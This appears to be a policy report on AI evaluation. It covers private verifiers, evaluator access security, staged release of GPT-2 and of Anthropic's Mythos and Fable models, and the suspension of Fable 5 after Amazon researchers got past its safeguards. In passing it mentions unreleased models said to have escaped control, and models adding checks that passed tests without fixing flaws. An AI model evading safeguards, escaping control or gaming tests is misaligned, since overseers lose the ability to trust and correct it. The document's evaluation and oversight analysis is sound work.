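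A system of private verifiers has to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient one. Suppose three verifiers would each reject a borderline model half the time, independently of one another. If the company could try all three in private and report only the best result, its chance of getting at least one pass would be:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

A company could hire several verifiers and publish only the most favorable result, just as it could test several private variants of a model and publish only the best score. To prevent this, companies would have to register each evaluation before it starts, so that they could not hide a failed one.

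The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also propose civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Leading models outgrew METR's tasks in about seven months, so a testing regime designed for today's models could be out of date before it begins.

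### Making deeper access secure

The security case for limiting access gets stronger as access gets deeper. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can read a model's internal states may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps including its weights. A thief with the weights could remove the safeguards and run the model anywhere, and the developer could not take it back. This harm could easily exceed the benefit of one more evaluation.

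Hurel and colleagues therefore rate each security risk separately for six kinds of access, including to a model's internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. They recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time, and planning as if a breach will happen. Their workshops included 39 experts, but the ratings are judgements, not counts of actual leaks.

Some protective measures let evaluators run better tests, and others only keep secrets.

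| Measure | What it protects | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Testing through an interface on the company's servers | The weights | Allows retraining and a view of the internals |
| Supervised reading rooms | Internal documents | Lets testers see what the company has already tried |
| Accounts that expire | Everything, once the test ends | None, if the period is long enough |
| Confidentiality terms | Trade secrets and dangerous details | None directly, though companies may share more |
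| A ban on storing evaluators' questions and the model's answers | The evaluators' methods | Keeps the questions usable for later models |

Controlled interfaces offer the most, because they make Level 2 and perhaps Level 3 possible without handing over the model. But testers can use only the tools the interface provides, and must trust that its readings are accurate. Security settings can also hinder testing. The Code suggests limiting the rate of a model's output to make theft harder, but evaluators need many answers to find rare behaviour. A company could set a higher limit for evaluators and watch their accounts more closely.

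Giving people only the information they need is sound security practice, but it is awkward in an investigation because evaluators often can't say in advance which documents will matter. If METR had to name the incidents it wanted to read about, it could ask only about those it already suspected. A list of all the company's internal tests and incidents, with the sensitive details removed, would let evaluators choose what to request.

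Another conflict concerns logs. Charnock and colleagues recommend recording what evaluators do on company systems, so that misuse of a version with reduced safeguards can be traced. But the Code forbids companies to store or analyse evaluators' questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them. An independent third party could hold the full logs and open them only if misuse is suspected, while the company records only when and how much evaluators use the system.

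In principle, cryptography could protect both the company's secrets and the evaluator's. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, can run the evaluator's test on the company's model without revealing either side's secrets to the other. A zero-knowledge proof can convince an auditor that a company ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues think both still need to become more efficient and easier to use. Evaluators would also need to inspect the code that produces zero-knowledge proofs, since a mistake in the set-up can make them forgeable, as one did in the Swiss voting system.

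A much simpler tool could help when the model version changes. The developer could give the evaluator a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor with access to the company's servers could later check whether the released model has the same fingerprint. This would show whether the test result applies to the model people are using, though it would not make the test any deeper.

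Legal protection for good-faith testers brings in people whom no company has invited. A promise like the one made to participants in the Swiss test would protect people who try to get past a public model's safeguards and report what they find. It would do little for testing an unreleased model, which they can't reach. People who have worked for a company face another risk, because the company may sue them for revealing what they learned. The Code says one sign of a healthy company culture is that the company doesn't retaliate, through legal action or otherwise, against people who inform the authorities about serious risks. That is weaker than a right a tester could enforce in court.

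### Can a secret result support public trust?

In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and that audits should be mandatory and independent. They also complained that companies had not been fully open about unreleased models that escaped control. But a mandatory audit can still produce a secret report, so the public needs some reason to believe the report matters.

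That reason can come from what happens after a bad result. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and a secret test catches 80% of those without raising any false alarms. If d is the share of dangerous models, c the test's chance of catching one, and r the chance that the company releases a model despite a bad result, then the share of released models that are dangerous is:

d(1 − c + cr) / [d(1 − c + cr) + (1 − d)]

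| After a bad result, the company | Share of released models that are dangerous |
|---|---|
| Never releases the model | 2.2% |
| Releases it half the time | 6.3% |
| Always releases it | 10% |

A binding rule against selling dangerous models can support trust even when people can't see the test report, because they can infer from a model's release that it passed. But if the evaluation is voluntary and unpublished, people who know only that the government tested a model have learned nothing about its safety, however good the test was. OpenAI's decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company may act on a bad result without a binding rule, but one case gives little idea of how often companies do.

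If a test catches only 30% of dangerous models, 7.2% of released models will be dangerous even if companies always obey the result. A regulator could measure the test's catch rate on deliberately faulty models and publish it without revealing anything about a commercial model.

CAISI could publish more about its own evaluations without disclosing dangerous information. For each one, it could list the model, the dates, the kinds of access and whether the company changed anything afterwards. If naming an unreleased model would reveal a company's plans, CAISI could delay the entry until the model is released or cancelled.

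When testers find a way around a safety filter, CAISI can publish it after the company has repaired the filter, much as Pwn2Own's organisers give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. But if a model has written workable instructions for a weapon, those instructions remain dangerous after the company fixes the model. In that case, CAISI could publish only that it found them and what the company did about it.

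## Staged release: GPT-2 in 2019 and restricted models in 2026

Before a launch, a few evaluators have a few weeks at most with a new model. A developer can keep testing after that through staged release, which means releasing the model in steps and watching what happens at each one. OpenAI made this approach widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It released GPT-2 to the public, starting with weaker versions. In 2026 Anthropic instead gave a small group of organisations full-strength access to its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

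### GPT-2's four sizes

GPT-2 learned from eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue almost any opening with a page or so of coherent text. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* and said it would not release the full model. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and fraudulent messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

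OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months, ending on 5 November, according to Synced (2019). A model's size is its number of parameters, also called weights.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | Share of full size | What OpenAI shared with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | The small model and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and the two larger models for selected partners |
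| August | 774 million | 50% | Both larger models, for four research institutions |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | The full model and a program for detecting its text |

By August, OpenAI had given each of the four institutions a different question. Cornell University studied how easily people believe the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of texts.

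Cornell's researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. That was reasonable for text from the unmodified model, but the scores were a poor guide to what a determined propagandist could do. The Middlebury team showed that fine-tuned versions could write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

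### How much misuse could OpenAI have seen?

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is only modest reassurance, because misuse of GPT-2 was hard to see. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose it also cleared 95% of human writing, and one article in 1,000 came from GPT-2. The share of flagged articles that really came from GPT-2 would be:

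0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

About 98% of the alarms would be false, so nobody could have counted misuse this way. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. People would probably have noticed a large, clumsy campaign anyway, but they might have missed a careful one. The public also had nothing larger than the half-size model until the last day of the nine months, so that period produced almost no evidence about public misuse of the full model.

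The early stages were better at revealing unexpected uses. Within months of the first release, a developer turned GPT-2 into DeepTabNine, a tool that completes code. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, so someone testing whether it could write fake news would have had little reason to try code completion.

### What withholding GPT-2 prevented

Critics complained that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims without the full model. OpenAI said that the model wrote reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics and did worse on technical ones. Outsiders could not check this from the published samples, because OpenAI had chosen them by hand and admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking".

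In May, OpenAI answered part of this complaint by publishing about 250,000 sample outputs for each model and setting, which let outsiders judge the typical output of a model they didn't have. They still could not try their own prompts or fine-tune the full model, so they could say little about its worst-case performance.

Withholding the model also gave OpenAI less time than it might seem. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had publicly released a full-size model. A leak can end a stage of a release even sooner. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

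OpenAI also could not take back any version of GPT-2 once people had downloaded it, though it could delay the next one. Anthropic kept Mythos on hosted services, where it could withdraw access.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with Project Glasswing, a programme for using it. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable models. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other unnamed organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage and promised a public report within 90 days.

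| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations receive Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards, to the public |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after a US government order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with more safeguards |
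| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, without using the model directly |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the June group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It names none of them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

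The August step gave customers the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches can't ask for an attack. This is a sensible way to widen the benefits, but it gives these customers little chance to learn how the model behaves when someone tests its limits.

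In late 2026 the newest version, Mythos 5.2, was still available only to vetted organisations, although it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two differ in their safeguards, so public use of Fable tests its safeguards as well as the model.

### What Anthropic disclosed

At launch, Anthropic described a few flaws that developers had already patched. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

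Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, well within the promised 90 days. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report that shares its main title with the launch page, says that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. It gives only totals and a few examples, because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Claude model.

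Bruce Schneier, the critic of cracking contests, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while almost none of the flaws had a patch. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The lack of detail makes his claim as hard to prove as Anthropic's opposite claim.

Anthropic partly addresses the problem of trust by keeping a public ledger of flaws in open-source software. The ledger holds a digital fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a fingerprint, even if it withdraws the finding. Readers can therefore count some of the failures, which they can't do for private variants on Chatbot Arena. But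 a fingerprint doesn't show that a flaw is real or serious, and the ledger covers only about a fifth of the candidate flaws.

### Few fixes for many flaws

By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects. Another 193 were waiting for a report, and the rest were duplicates or withdrawn. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about:

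217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4%

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its dashboard, where 629 of 5,087 reported flaws (12%) are patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the ledger lists only 217 of those 629 as "fixed". The higher number is probably the better estimate of repairs, since it includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Neither number includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products.

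Even the higher count shows a growing backlog. On 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In the following 164 days maintainers patched 532 more, or about 3.2 a day, while the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day. If Anthropic reported nothing new, clearing the rest at that pace would take:

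(5,087 − 629) / 3.2 ≈ 1,390 days

That is almost four years. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Some of the reported flaws may never need a fix, so the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests. But defenders have used only part of their head start.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) goes further and questions the value of the findings. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and knew of only two that attackers had used. This is weak evidence against the programme, because the number could be low either because most of the flaws were useless to attackers or because defenders found them before attackers could exploit them. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its article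 with an advertisement for its products.

VulnCheck's example from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is more troubling. Curl's maintainers assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not security flaws and the other six were minor. On its dashboard, Anthropic says that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Both figures can be right, because the firms reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and count a real bug as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without the firms' check, often because maintainers had asked for everything.

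Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that human checking is the bottleneck. As early as May, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. A laboratory test can measure how many flaws a model finds, but Anthropic could only learn how many reports volunteers can handle by sending them reports.

### OpenAI's programme for security work

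OpenAI also gives selected defenders special access through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In June 2026 it announced Project Daybreak, in which partners use its models to find and repair flaws. One of the models offered through Trusted Access, GPT-5.5, was already public, so outsiders could at least study the ordinary version, while Mythos Preview had no public version. OpenAI was also testing a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with selected partners, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*.

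Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, used this kind of access to test how well models repair flaws. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, they gave six serious, complex flaws to ChatGPT 5.5 under OpenAI's programme and to Claude Opus 4.8 under Anthropic's equivalent. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added a check that passed the tests but didn't fix the cause.

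The study covered only six flaws, all difficult, and neither model was Mythos. Still, it is a reason for caution about clearing the backlog with automatic patches. It also shows that vetted users can publish unwelcome results about both companies.

### What a stage can detect

Early users can reveal rare faults that a short laboratory test would miss. Suppose a developer gives a model to 1,000 trusted users, and each uses it 100 times a month. If a fault arises at random once in 100,000 uses, the chance that it appears at least once in the first month is:

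1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

After three months the chance is 95%. A laboratory test of 2,000 tasks would have a 2% chance of producing the same fault. But the developer also has to hear about the fault. If users notice and report it only one time in five, the chance of a report in the first month falls to 18%. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, which can reveal unreported faults but somewhat reduces users' privacy.

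A weakness that only hostile users look for is different. If some elaborate sequence of requests switches off a model's safeguards, 1,000 people doing ordinary work may never type it, however many months they have. Now suppose the developer opens the model to a million people, of whom one in 10,000 is hostile. If each of those 100 attackers has a 5% chance of finding the weakness in a month, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

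1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A release limited to trusted users would have given no warning. OpenAI Five's public Arena is a milder example, since the bot's worst losses came only after thousands of strangers could look for its weaknesses.

The suspension of Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to interpret such a discovery. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of requests. Yet three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic could comply only by disabling the model for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the order followed work by Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to get information about conducting a cyberattack.

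In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method it had seen was narrow and revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If so, the earlier testers had missed little of importance. Anthropic had also warned at launch that narrow methods would exist. The finders were from Amazon, whose cloud business was one of the first Glasswing partners, so friendly organisations can find weaknesses when someone there sets out to look.

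Most early users have other work to do, and some have reasons to keep quiet. A Glasswing partner that criticises the model in public might worry about losing access to it, and it won't want to advertise flaws in its own products. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, anticipated the worry about losing access and proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. A board could reserve places for critics and for people whose work the developer hadn't thought of. It would help less with attackers, so the developer would have to hire people to imitate them by trying to break the model.

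### Turning a stage into a test

Project Glasswing mainly gave defenders a head start, and an organisation can use Mythos well for that purpose without testing the model itself. To learn whether a wider release would be safe, a developer has to choose a specific question beforehand, such as whether the model takes a seriously harmful action without permission more than once in a million uses.

That question also determines how large the stage must be. If n uses produce no serious faults, the true fault rate is probably below about 3/n, at the 95% level. The 1,000 trusted users would produce 100,000 uses in a month, so a month without serious faults could still be consistent with a rate as high as one in 33,000. At that rate, a million people using the model equally often would encounter 3,000 serious faults a month. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million uses without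 a serious fault, or a month with 30,000 users. Expanding thirtyfold is therefore much easier to justify than going directly to a million users.

Users should be required to report serious faults within a few days and should have the right to publish them once the developer has had time to respond. The developer should publish how many people took part, how often they used the model and what they reported. It should also record every change to the model or its safeguards, such as the safeguards Anthropic added to Fable 5 before the model returned.

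Finally, the developer should say in advance what would make it stop or go further. In August 2019 OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plan to release the full GPT-2, but it did not say how much misuse would be enough. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 a week later. Without a published standard, outsiders could not see what had changed in that week, though the safeguards may have been almost ready when Anthropic wrote the statement.

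A published standard would also have helped in the dispute that followed. Anthropic and the government could have agreed before the launch that a universal jailbreak would require immediate suspension and a narrow one a repair within a set number of days. They might still have argued about which kind the Amazon researchers had found, but an independent tester could have settled that by trying the same method on a wider range of requests.
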